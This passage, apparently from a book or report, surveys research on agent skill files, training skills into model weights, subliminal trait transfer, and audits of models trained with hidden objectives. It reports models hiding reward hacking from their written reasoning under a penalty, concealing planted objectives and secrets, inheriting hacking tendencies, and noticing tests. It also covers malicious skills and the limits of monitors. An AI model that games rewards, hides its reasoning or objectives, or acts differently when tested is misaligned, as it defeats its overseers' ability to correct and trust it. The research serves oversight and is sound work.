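Outside experiments, it is often impossible to tell who wrote a skill file. *Scientific Agent Skills* describes a research library whose makers usually start from a language model's draft, then review the text by hand and try out the workflow where they can. Zhang and colleagues found explicit signs of AI authorship in 14.4 percent of 138,133 public skill files, but many AI-written files carry no such signs. About 19 percent of the files with these signs contained something unsafe, such as a password or a command that deletes files without confirmation, compared with 8 percent of the rest. This difference does not show that agents write worse skills, because people who are careless about safety may also be more likely to leave the signs in.

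### Auditing collections of skills

Researchers have audited skills by scanning the text of very large collections and by running smaller numbers of skills to see what happens.

The best-known scan, reported in *Agent Skills* (Ling, Zhong and Huang, 2026), covered 40,285 skills listed on the marketplace skills.sh on 5 February 2026. A language model read each file and graded the worst harm the skill could do. It put 54 percent in the safest class and 5 percent in a class for privacy risks. Another 30 percent could take actions such as sending messages or changing documents, and 9 percent had critical powers such as running any command on the user's computer. Because the grades are based on what a skill can do, a skill for sending email can be graded as risky without having a fault.

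The results of scans for faults also need careful reading. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports potentially dangerous patterns in 26.1 percent of skills. Only 5.2 percent had severe patterns that suggested malice, and most of the other flagged cases looked like carelessness. Zhang and colleagues found at least one defect in 91.8 percent of the files they examined, but they counted trivial defects, such as repeating the skill's name as a heading (44 percent). More seriously, 52 percent lacked an explanation of when to use the skill.

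Results also depend on how researchers collect the files. *SkillReducer* (2026) reports that 26.4 percent of 55,315 public skills had no description, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that about 2 percent of theirs lacked one.

The SkillAudit project tested skills by running them, because reading a file cannot show what an agent will do with it. *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026) describes tests of 226 highly ranked skill packages from 23 kinds of occupation. For each skill, a language model devised three tasks, and an agent attempted each task with and without the skill. Another model marked the results against a checklist. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, agents passed 76 percent of the checks without a skill and 95 percent with one, though on average agents with a skill took longer and used more tokens. The project chose tasks likely to be difficult for the agent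 without the skill, so the gain in everyday work is probably smaller.

For safety, a model first scanned each package for 21 kinds of risk. The project then set up situations in which an agent might act on each suspected risk, and deducted points from 100:

safety score = 100 − sum of (severity × confidence that the risk exists × confidence that an agent would act on it)

Severity is 15 for a serious risk, 10 for a medium one and 5 for a minor one, and the score cannot fall below 10. SkillAudit calls a skill risky if it scores below 80, and 17 of the 226 skills (7.5 percent) did. This standard is lenient, because a skill with one serious risk, confirmed beyond doubt, would still score 85.

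The same files were more dangerous with some models than with others. The tests confirmed 53 percent of the suspected risks when agents ran on GPT-5.4, compared with 23 percent on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which more often refused to take the risky step. An overseer who approves a skill for one model would need to test it again before using it with another.

### The skill that ended with documentation

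A skill can also change an agent's work without changing its score. In *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 do 49 programming tasks twice, once with a relevant skill and once without. A program compared the two records of each task to find where the agent had read, written or run something different.

The skills raised the average share of tests passed by only 0.3 percentage points, and 45 of the 49 results did not change. Yet the program found 696 differences in behaviour and applied 522 labels to them, for effects such as copying text from the skill or creating files nobody had requested. Some of these differences would have appeared without the skills, because a language model rarely does a task the same way twice. The researchers ran each version only once, so they cannot tell how many differences the skills caused.

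One skill made the result worse. The task was to write a set of prompts for a language model and a program to evaluate them. The agent's work passed every test without the skill and 80 percent of the tests with it.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the skill's last step, which tells the agent to "commit and document", meaning save the finished code and describe it. Most reviewers would approve of that instruction. Without the skill, the agent ran its tests, ran the program again, wrote the documentation, and then ran the program once more before tidying up. With the skill, it ran the tests, ran the program once, looked at the output and stopped. According to the researchers, the agent took the last step as a sign that the job was finished, so it skipped checks it would otherwise have made. Readers of the file could not have predicted this unless they knew how the agent behaves without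 the skill.

The evidence for this account is incomplete. The paper reproduces only part of the skill, and that part omits the final step. The published record also shows no commit, and the agent using the skill wrote its documentation before the program, not at the end. There was only one run of each kind, so the lower score could be due to chance. The final step is a separate line of text, so an overseer could easily test the account by deleting that line and repeating the task twenty times with each version of the file.

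None of the program's labels for harmful influence applied to this case, so an automatic audit that relied on them would have missed it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that skills should describe what a correct result looks like and leave the steps to the agent. This might prevent early stopping, but a reviewer would then have less of the procedure to read before approving a skill.

### Libraries that nobody has read

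A skill that works well alone may stop working when somebody adds another. In *SkillSeam*, Kang (2026) gave an agent one skill for recording expenses and one unrelated skill, and the agent started with the right file for all 32 requests. When Kang replaced the unrelated skill with a near-duplicate of the expenses skill, the agent opened the duplicate first for 15 of the 32 requests. The choice could depend on wording. The agent opened the original when asked to "record one personal expense" and the duplicate when asked to "log one personal purchase".

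The original file was identical in both conditions, so comparing its versions would have shown no change. An overseer has to review the whole library. Overlap between skills seems to matter more than the number of skills, since agents with 64 skills did not do consistently worse than agents with four. In another test, two skills were said to cover the same jobs, and the agent reported a conflict in 14 of 16 cases when Kang asked it to check. When it did the work without being asked to check, it used the wrong skill in only 3 of 32 cases. These are small experiments by one researcher, but the conditions for such conflicts are common. Ling and colleagues found that 46 percent of the skills on the marketplace shared a name with at least one other.

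The amount of text is a more basic obstacle. The average SKILL.md file in Ling and colleagues' collection had 1,895 tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need nearly two years of full-time work to read every SKILL.md file once, without reading any scripts. On 25 January 2026 alone, users added 8,857 skills, which would take about five months to read. No company needs all of these skills, but someone has to decide which ones to use. According to the SkillAudit paper, developers mostly rely on a skill's own claims, its popularity ratings and its download count.

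Harmful skill files are easy to distribute. Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign in which attackers placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a major marketplace and stole passwords and cryptocurrency. Automatic scanners help, but they raise false alarms. Zhang and colleagues examined 108 appeals against one marketplace's security warnings and found that 63 concerned legitimate security skills, which mentioned passwords because they were designed to check them. They also asked a language model to repair 200 defective skills. It fixed 58 percent of the defects but none of the instructions to bypass a safety check.

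Better organisation would make each file quicker to review. Liu (2026), in *Contractual Skills*, points out that ordinary skill files often leave unclear what information the agent needs, which actions it must not take and when a person has to approve. Whether the output is acceptable may also depend on expectations that nobody has written down. Liu rewrote eight public skills with a labelled section for each of these. Language models judging the results found critical errors in 1.3 percent of cases, down from 8.3 percent. In a separate experiment, skills with similar information but no labelled sections scored almost as well, so the extra information may account for most of the improvement. The labels still give a reviewer a fixed place to look for, say, the approval rules. Enforcing those rules takes separate software, such as the program that caps refunds, because an agent can disregard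 instructions in a file.

### How Meta's agents documented a data pipeline

Agents can also write down know-how that people have left unwritten. Meta (2026) describes trying to use AI agents on one of its large data-processing systems, which had more than 4,100 files in three programming languages. The agents often produced code that ran but was subtly wrong, because they lacked knowledge that experienced engineers had. For example, two modes of the system used different names for the same operation, and confusing them gave wrong output with no error message. Older data also depended on some values labelled "deprecated", so these had to stay, although the label normally means that programmers may remove them.

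Meta set more than 50 specialised agents to work on the problem. Some read every file and answered five questions about each part of the system, including how people usually changed it, what caused failures and what knowledge was buried in the code comments. Others turned the answers into short guides, then criticised and corrected them. The agents produced 59 guides of 25 to 35 lines each, which together recorded more than 50 patterns that were not obvious from the code.

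In preliminary tests on six tasks, agents with the guides made about 40 percent fewer tool calls (actions such as searching or opening a file). Meta also says that getting guidance on complex changes now takes about 30 minutes, down from about two days of research and conversations with engineers.

Meta says that none of these patterns had been written down before, but the agents worked from code and comments and did not interview anyone, so they could recover only knowledge that had left some trace in the files. This knowledge was probably relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, which people can put into words once they realise that somebody needs it. An engineer's feel for which changes are likely to cause trouble may have left no trace.

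The evidence that the guides are correct is also limited. Other agents rated the guides' quality, and the score rose from 3.65 to 4.20 out of 5 over three rounds of review. Meta confirmed that every file the guides mention exists, but a guide can name a real file and still be wrong about it. The post does not report that engineers checked the 50 patterns, and six tasks are too few to reveal a rare mistake. Meta acknowledges research in which AI-written guides made agents less successful on well-known public code. It replies that models had already learned that code in training, whereas its own system was private.

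The guides' main advantage for an overseer is that they are short. Meta puts them at about 1,000 tokens each, so an engineer could read all 59 in roughly three hours and correct the errors. Someone would have to keep doing this, though, because automated jobs check and revise the guides every few weeks.

### What people need in order to oversee agents

An agent may not follow a skill file, even if the file is correct and a person has read it carefully. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe what checking an agent's work involves in practice. They observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing how well agents did ordinary research tasks.

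In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent's answer was close enough to the correct one to pass. When the scientists reviewed its steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the group, and that this fly happened to move at about the average speed. One of them called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The laboratory could put the correct method in a skill file, but it would still have to review the agent's steps to see whether the agent had used it.

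Passi and Singh argue that people can oversee an agent only if they know what it can do and how it tends to fail, can observe its intermediate steps as well as its output, can control which tools and data it may use, and can intervene in time. In the products Passi and Singh examined, developers had concentrated on intervention, with features such as requests for approval and pause buttons, which are of little use to people who can't tell when to press them.

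More records do not necessarily help human oversight. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two American presidents born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which a person would have had to read to check a one-line answer.

The laboratory's lead researcher, Ryo, relied on a simpler check. When an agent analysed how flies walk, he looked at a graph of the left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall alternately. If they don't, something went wrong early in the analysis. The check takes seconds, but it requires knowing how flies walk, and it misses some errors. If an agent moves data between two programming languages that number video frames differently, every label can be one frame out while the graph still looks right.

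Giving fuller instructions beforehand also has drawbacks. The scientists disagreed about how much of the method to include in an agent's task. An agent given few instructions had to guess, and it did slightly worse in one small experiment. With full instructions, the agent used more tokens, and the scientists had already done much of the thinking.

These observations come from a laboratory that tested agents and had experts with time to examine their mistakes. Most workplaces will do less testing and have less expert time. Passi and Singh therefore place much of the responsibility on the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. They want builders to let a user select any part of an agent's output and see the steps that produced it. Before adopting an agent, organisations should insist on access to the records and on the right to an independent review. They should also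 decide in advance who may stop the agent, withdraw its passwords or order the work redone, and give those people the training and working hours to do so.

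## Skills trained into weights

An overseer who finds a bad instruction in a skill file can delete the line. Internalisation, which trains the skill into the model's weights, removes that option because it turns explicit know-how into something closer to tacit knowledge. Frederick Taylor's planners and MYCIN's developers had done the reverse, turning tacit knowledge into written rules.

### From file to weights

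In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method. An agent attempts many tasks with the skill file in its input, and the developers save the runs that succeed. They delete the file from the saved runs and train the same model to produce the same reasoning and actions without it. They then deploy the trained model without the file.

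In symbols, the first two steps are:

collecting runs: yₜ is drawn from P(y | p, s, hₜ; θ₀)

training: adjust θ to raise the average of log P(yₜ | p, hₜ; θ)

Here p is the task, s is the skill file, hₜ is what has happened so far in the run, yₜ is what the agent writes or does next, and θ₀ is the original set of weights. The second line doesn't include s, so the new weights θ have to make up for its absence.

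In 2023, developers used this method to make the chatbot Llama 2-Chat safer. They had the model answer questions with safety instructions in its input, then trained it on its own answers with the instructions removed.

Developers have practical reasons for training skills into weights. A skill file helps only while it is in the agent's input, and the agent has to process it again every time. A company that loads a 2,000-token file for each of a million claims pays for two billion tokens. An agent with a large library may also open the wrong file or none at all.

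The trained model can also perform better than the original model did with the file. Liu and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 274 simulated household tasks, such as finding a laptop and looking at it under a desk lamp. It completed 39 percent of them unaided and 68 percent with the skill file in its input. After the skill was trained into its weights, it completed 84 percent without the file.

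The extra skill probably came from practice, since the researchers had trained the model only on successful runs. The file also contributed. The model reached 83 percent when trained on 773 successful runs collected with the file, but only 55 percent when trained on the same number collected without it. An overseer who keeps the old file therefore knows where much of the skill came from, but the file no longer describes everything the model has learned.

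### Agents that cite a missing file

The study mainly examined a side effect of internalisation. When the skill file was in its input, the agent often mentioned the file in its reasoning, and training on those runs taught the model to keep mentioning it after it was removed. One trained agent wrote, "According to the skills, I should first locate the desklamp", although its input contained no skills.

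Liu and colleagues measured how often this happened on the household tasks, an online shopping task and a set of grid puzzles, using models with about four and nine billion weights. When they removed the file and adjusted all the weights, agents cited the missing guidance in 12 to 46 percent of test runs. The rate depended heavily on the training method, as the household results for the smaller model show. None of the agents in this table had the file during the test.

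| Training method | Tasks completed | Runs citing absent guidance | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 1.5% | none |
| Imitating runs, file kept in the training input | 76.3% | 1.8% | not given |
| Imitating runs, file removed | 83.9% | 16.1% | 1.3 |
| File removed, citing sentences masked | 85.0% | 4.4% | 1.3 |
| File removed, citing sentences rewritten | 85.4% | 1.8% | 1.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, skills gradually withdrawn | 81.0% | 2.9% | 19.1 |
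| Reinforcement learning on task success | 92.0% | 0.0% | 5.7 |

The researchers first told the agent not to mention the skill while it was producing the runs. On 1,000 household tasks, the share of runs with references to the skill rose from 39 to 52 percent, partly because the agent began citing this instruction. Further training that rewarded task success did not solve the problem either, because an agent can complete a task while citing a document that does not exist.

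Their own method finds the offending sentences before training. For each word, it compares the original model's predictions with and without the file:

Δ = log P(word | file present) − log P(word | file absent)

A large Δ means the word depends on the file. But the file also makes sensible plans more likely, so a program also uses the model's activations to distinguish "I should open the container" from "According to the guide, I should open the container". Masking then makes the training process ignore the selected sentences. With the smaller model, masking covered at most 1.2 percent of the tokens. On the shopping task, masking a similar number of randomly chosen sentences had no benefit.

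The false citations are a nuisance for anyone investigating an agent's mistakes, because they refer to a source that nobody can consult. But they also suggest that somebody trained the agent on a skill file. In the examples Liu and colleagues give, agents trained by the improved method took the same actions as before but stopped mentioning the skill. Their output is more accurate about what is in their input, but it leaves investigators less evidence of where the habit came from. Developers should therefore record which skill files they have trained into their agents.

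Reinforcement learning on task success produced the most capable of the seven agents in the table. This method rewards any behavior that succeeds at the task, and it needs no skill file, so some of an agent's skills may never have been written in a document that could be kept.

### A 400-word file and its replacement

Suppose a shop has a 400-word skill file for damaged items. It gives the seven-day limit, tells the agent to request a photograph of the packaging if glass is broken, and sends suspected fraud to a clerk. The shop internalises the file using low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of training that leaves an original table of weights W alone and learns a correction to it:

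W′ = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-16 correction uses a table B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and a table A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent of the 16,777,216 in W. But a large model has many such tables, and correcting 128 of them takes 128 × 131,072 = 16,777,216 numbers, as many as W contains.

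An overseer can read the skill file before use in under two minutes. Reading the correction at one number a second would take her about 4,660 hours, and she would still not know the time limit. She would do better to test the agent by submitting the same claim with dates from day one to day fourteen and seeing where the approvals stop. But she can find only the rules she thinks to test. If the agent had also learned from its successful runs to approve any claim that mentions a lawyer, she would not discover this from her fourteen claims.

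The overseer also has to compare versions by testing them. If the shop raises the limit from seven days to fourteen, one number changes in the file, but retraining may change most of the 16.8 million numbers in the correction. As with the two-weight returns network, some of those changes may make no difference to the agent's decisions. The overseer can run both versions on a thousand old claims and look at the decisions that differ. She can work out the new limit from these if enough of the claims fall between day eight and day fourteen.

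If the agent refuses a valid claim, an investigator can no longer look up the clause that applied, and the agent's reasoning may refer to a returns guide that isn't in its input. The investigator can still resubmit the claim, changing one detail at a time. That might show that a missing photograph caused the refusal, but not whether the shop meant the rule to cover that kind of item.

A correction trained into a model's weights has no headings that list what it covers. In Li's survey of changing skill libraries, trained-in skills are the only group that nobody can inspect as text, edit without retraining, or move freely between models. Developers can check them only by testing how the agent behaves.

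Weights have an advantage over skill files when the shop wants to limit who gets the skill. The shop can keep B and A in a separate file with restricted access, and a thief who copied them would also need a compatible model, whereas a stolen skill file works with almost any agent. This advantage shrinks if the shop merges the correction into W, because everyone with access to the model can then use the skill. A customer who submits enough claims can also discover the seven-day limit the same way the overseer can.

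The last use of a document is that people can correct or remove one part of it. The shop can undo the whole correction exactly by subtracting B × A, but it can't remove just the rule about glass, because nobody knows which numbers produce it. To remove that rule, the shop would need to have kept the skill file so that it could edit it, collect new runs, train again and retest the other rules. The training itself might take little more than an hour, as it did for the household agent. Liu and colleagues warn that a model may keep following a rule it has internalised even when its visible instructions conflict with that rule, so adding a new instruction to the agent's input may not be enough.

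### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

An overseer who can't read the correction might read the saved runs instead, since they are ordinary text. This is expensive. Having a language model check the larger model's 2,281 successful puzzle runs cost about $1,200. A more serious problem is that text can pass a trait to a model without mentioning it, as experiments on subliminal learning have shown.

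Cloud and colleagues introduced this experimental design in 2025, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the steps. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love cats. They give the teacher an unrelated task, such as continuing number sequences, and train a student model on its answers. Then they ask the student about animals. If the student has come to favour cats, it has picked up the preference from the number sequences. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a filter removed any explicit reference to the animal from the data before training.

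A toy example shows how this could happen when the teacher and student start as copies of one network. The network uses a single weight, u = 1, both to continue number sequences and to rate cats. Training the teacher to rate cats higher raises its u to 1.2, which also slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that learns to imitate those numbers will move its own u from 1 towards 1.2, so it will rate cats higher too. A different network might use separate weights for numbers and cats, so it could learn to imitate the numbers without changing how it rates cats.

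Cloud and colleagues gave a more general mathematical argument along these lines. They also did not find the effect between models with separate random starting weights, which suggested that a shared starting point was necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that the student can recover the bias from the numbers only if it has the same internal structures as the teacher. Two networks will share those structures only if they start out alike or develop them by training on similar data.

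In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) taught small models to prefer a particular animal, then trained student models on filtered numbers that these teachers generated. Control students learned from numbers generated by an unbiased model. The researchers then counted the students that preferred the animal more strongly than every control did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
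|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different kinds of model (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The permutation tests compared these counts with what chance would produce, and ruled out luck in every row. The effect therefore does not require a shared starting point, but it is far stronger with one. Most of the Pythia models had only 160 million weights, so the percentages may not hold for the models that companies deploy.

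In internalisation, the teacher and student are the same model, except that the teacher has a skill file in its input. Subliminal learning works best in a similar arrangement. A skill file with an unwanted slant might therefore pass that slant to the student through the runs, even if someone had removed every sentence expressing it from them. This risk is plausible but still needs testing, because the experiments described here used instructed or specially trained teachers, not skill files.

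Reading the numbers did not reveal the trait because no single number expressed it. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. Pythia students trained on these sequences still picked up 40 to 92 percent of the original effect. OLMo students picked up only 5 to 36 percent, so the order or context of the numbers must have carried more of the effect in those models. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced most of the transfer to the rare positions where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens.

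A careful inspector could find that the teacher used some numbers unusually often. But the link between those numbers and an animal exists only in the model's weights, so the inspector could not know what the pattern meant.

Teachers can pass on harmful traits as well as harmless ones like a liking for cats. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained students only on numbers from a teacher that tended to cheat in a game by hacking. The students attempted to hack in 58 percent of episodes. In all the study's experiments, the students remained below their teachers' level.

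Checking only for the intended trait may also miss others. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often acquire traits related to the teacher's, especially early in training. This is somewhat surprising if transfer works as *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* suggests, since that account gives no reason to expect a teacher that likes tigers and one that likes lions to produce similar numbers.

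Overseers now have some early tools for this. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identified the acquired traits without the training data, by comparing the student's LoRA correction with directions that stand for particular words in the original model. Earlier work had recovered a trait from the data by automatically searching for a prompt that would account for it. Both approaches look promising for traits that a word or short instruction can name, but a returns procedure with several conditions would be harder to find this way.

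### A penalty on written reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, and an overseer can read it to see how they used a skill. Training can make this record less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalized reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended. The run accidentally applied this penalty to the model's written reasoning.

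Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

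If the 26 percent rise applies to the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while those it discussed would have fallen from about 89 to about 80. An overseer who tracked the problem by counting suspicious words would have believed it had shrunk by more than half.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden when the penalty was calculated. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in the other run. These are only two runs, but the effect is easy to explain. The model can reduce the penalty either by giving up a shortcut or by not writing about it, and changing the wording may be easier.

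The masking method for skill files is gentler than penalizing certain sentences, because it only ignores them. But it produces an agent that uses a skill without mentioning it, so developers who adopt the method should check that the agent still reports other things overseers need to know.

### Memory and reasoning that people cannot read

In May 2026, the British AI Security Institute published *Loss of Oversight*, a report that considered how far such changes might go. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities, and reviewed the research literature. They concluded that current oversight "rests on foundations that are likely to erode" unless somebody intervenes.

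Two of the changes discussed in the report would affect know-how directly. Jordan Taylor, its lead author, explains in a post that AI systems currently store their memories as text. Future systems might store them as lists of numbers, or keep updating their weights between sessions. Future models might also reason entirely in their activations, without writing anything down. The experts disagreed about whether this hidden reasoning will replace written reasoning. If it does, UK AISI says, one of the strongest current sources of oversight will disappear.

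Overseers would still be able to watch what an agent does. The report treats this as a minimum level of oversight, which works best when the action itself is obviously harmful. For example, it would be easy to catch an agent that handles returns if it deleted the customer database. An undeserved refund would be harder to catch because granting it is the same action as granting a deserved one, and only the agent's reasons differ.

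These are expert judgements about the future, and the report rates how likely and how severe each problem is for the period before AI takes over AI research completely. Taylor himself is fairly positive about the present, and thinks overseers can usually catch a model that deliberately misbehaves, often by reading its reasoning. The report recommends that developers keep memory and reasoning in text where possible, and keep logs detailed enough to reproduce a model's behaviour after an incident.

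Updating weights between sessions is a form of continual learning, in which a model keeps training after its release. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* illustrates it with an imaginary programming assistant called CodeBot. Today, developers would evaluate CodeBot, release it with fixed weights and evaluate a new version months later. With continual learning, its weights would change whenever users accepted, rejected or corrected its suggestions. After six months, users would be working with a model that nobody had evaluated. If each user or company had its own copy, there would soon be many unevaluated models.

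American change control plans for medical devices rely on the manufacturer testing each update before releasing it. A model that changes after every conversation would need testing just as often, or limits on how much it may differ from the approved version.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that safety training currently benefits from coming last. Developers teach a model its skills, correct its behaviour and then freeze the weights. If the model keeps learning, something it picks up later could undo the correction. The post suggests that a model's goals might change because developers no longer control what it generalises from its experience, because it reasons about its own objectives and revises them, or because ideas spread between copies through shared memory. These arguments are speculative and depend on continual learning, which most deployed agents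 do not yet use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that it may arrive sooner than people commonly expect, and notes that much alignment research assumes fixed weights.

### How weights differ from a craftsman's skill

After internalisation, the returns agent resembles the clerk who has never opened the manual. In Collins's terms, some of what it knows is tacit for no deep reason. People can state the seven-day limit, because it was written in the file that the shop has since stopped using. They may not be able to state what raised the household agent from 68 to 84 percent. Nobody has described it, and nobody knows whether a description would be short enough to use.

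Weights differ from a craftsman's knowledge in other ways. Anyone with access can copy them exactly in minutes, whereas the Glasgow physicists needed a year of visits and letters to learn how to measure sapphire. A skill in weights also doesn't fade when people retire, so it escapes the kind of forgetting that MacKenzie and Spinardi thought might uninvent nuclear weapons. This lets an investigator examine the same model that made a mistake last March, whereas a clerk would have changed since then. But it also lets anyone who steals the weights keep the skill indefinitely. A model's bad habit appears wherever the shop has installed a copy, rather than at one desk as a clerk's would.

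Overseers can also test a model as often as they like, for example by submitting one claim ten thousand times with a different word changed each time. A clerk would get tired, notice the test and perhaps learn from it, but a model with fixed weights and no stored memory is unaffected by earlier claims. However, the model may recognise that it is being tested. UK AISI reports that the most advanced models increasingly do so and adjust their behaviour. Frederick Taylor's foreman avoided a similar problem by disguising his test batches of steel balls.

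Researchers can record and alter every activation while the model works, but they have no comparable access to a clerk's brain. How much they can learn this way depends on their tools, which are not yet mature enough for most safety-critical uses, according to the Institute's report.

A craftsman's explanations are easier to judge than a language model's, because people can ask her why she did something, watch how carefully she works and decide how far to trust her answer. Her answer may still be wrong. Clancey's doctors, for example, struggled to explain rules they followed every day. A language model will also answer such questions, usually more fluently, but it may cite a source that does not exist, as the agents did when they cited a missing skill file. Questioning also reveals some things more easily than others. The student models in the subliminal learning experiments named their favourite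 animal when asked, but somebody had to think of asking about animals. Jordan Taylor considers hidden goals much harder to find when the model itself is not aware of them.

A clerk can also be held responsible for her decisions. If she refuses valid claims, her manager can discipline her, and knowing this gives her a reason to take care and to ask for help when she is unsure. A shop can retrain or withdraw a model, but the model has no job or reputation to lose, so someone at the shop or at the company that trained the model has to answer to an angry customer for the decision. They can give a much better answer if they have kept the skill file, the training runs and each version of the weights. The 400-word file takes up almost no space, and it may be the only statement of what they meant the agent to learn.

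## Audits of models with a planted objective

If a shop's returns procedure exists only in a model's weights, the shop cannot tell how much an audit has missed, because it has nothing to compare the audit with. Researchers avoid this problem by training a model to have a known objective and conceal it, then challenging people or other models to find it. Since the researchers know the answer, they can score every attempt, as Frederick Taylor's foreman could score his inspectors on a prepared batch of steel balls.

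### The first auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set the pattern with *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave a model a single motive, to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about supposed mistakes by reward models, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes. It also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggests it had learned the general motive rather than a set of habits. They then trained it not to reveal the motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a model of this kind with dozens of odd behaviours, such as asking for tips and breaking coding conventions, that all had one cause.

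Four teams investigated the model without knowing its planted objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They examined the model's activations with sparse autoencoders, searched the training data, and tried prompts designed to trick the model into revealing the objective. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

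The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which of them mattered. Anthropic later said that the interpretability tools that succeeded in this game worked by helping the auditor trace odd behaviour back to the training data. Some of that data described the reward models' mistakes in ordinary English, so a team that found the right documents could read much of the answer. A developer trying to find out what a model has learned by accident may have no such documents.

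Once people know a model's planted objective, they cannot repeat the audit, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuditBench*. Later projects have therefore often used language models as auditors.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in a network's activations usually plays a part in many concepts, so it means little by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, stands for one recognisable thing. For activations x, the autoencoder computes

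features: f = max(0, W × x + b)

reconstruction: x̂ = D × f + c

Training chooses the tables W and D and the constants b and c to minimise

(length of x − x̂)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many features or large ones, and λ sets the balance between them. Each column of D is the direction in which one feature pushes the reconstruction. Researchers usually fix each column's length at 1, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking the features and enlarging D.

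Suppose the activations are two numbers, x = (3, 4), and there are three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let the rows of W be (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with b and c at zero. Multiplying W by x gives −1, −2 and 5, and replacing the negative numbers with zero leaves f = (0, 0, 5). The reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is exact. The features (3, 4, 0) would also reconstruct x exactly, but with λ = 0.1 their penalty is 0.7 instead of 0.5, so training favours the description with only one feature.

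These equations identify the feature only by number. To name it, somebody has to look at the texts that activate it most strongly. If they all concern broken glass, that person can call it the broken-glass feature. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes an autoencoder with 16 million features for the language model GPT-4. Auditors usually look only at the features that are active on a few chosen prompts, and have another model discard any features that seem to be noise.

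### Secret words and encoded instructions

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One gave hints about a word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Another followed instructions in the prompt that were encoded in Base64. The third gave advice suited to a woman, or to a man in another version, but denied knowing the user's gender. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret, with information about what kind of secret to look for that most auditors would lack.

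The best methods did not use the activations. In one, the auditor wrote the opening of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In another, from Marks and colleagues, the model wrote the user's half of the conversation, where its training in secrecy may have less effect. These methods succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on the encoded instructions and the user's gender. They mostly failed on the secret word because training had suppressed that English word, and they worked better when the researchers asked for it in another language.

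Sparse autoencoders also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to reveal a secret without using it, so the secret may not appear in the activations at that moment. Every tool that reads activations has this limit, so an overseer would probably find the returns agent's rule about broken glass only while the agent was handling a claim about glass.

### Comparing a model before and after training

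A developer who has kept the earlier version of a model can run the same text through both versions and subtract:

difference = activations after training − activations before training

An auditor can compare a model's activations on the same text before and after training. If the text is about the weather but the difference in activations relates to finance, the training was probably about finance. In 2025, Minder and colleagues gave such comparisons to a language-model agent. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the agent identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

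The method can look better on planted objectives than it would elsewhere, because training on one narrow subject leaves traces of it even when the model processes unrelated text. Cywiński and colleagues ran into a similar problem in an early draft, where their tools for reading activations were unrealistically effective on the secret-word model. They retrained the word and gender models with ten times as much unrelated chat as examples involving the secret, and the advantage went away.

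For the returns agent, a comparison would probably show that the latest training concerned returns, which the shop already knows. It is much less certain whether it could show that the limit had risen from seven days to fourteen, because these experiments scored auditors on finding the general subject.

### Asking a second model about the activations

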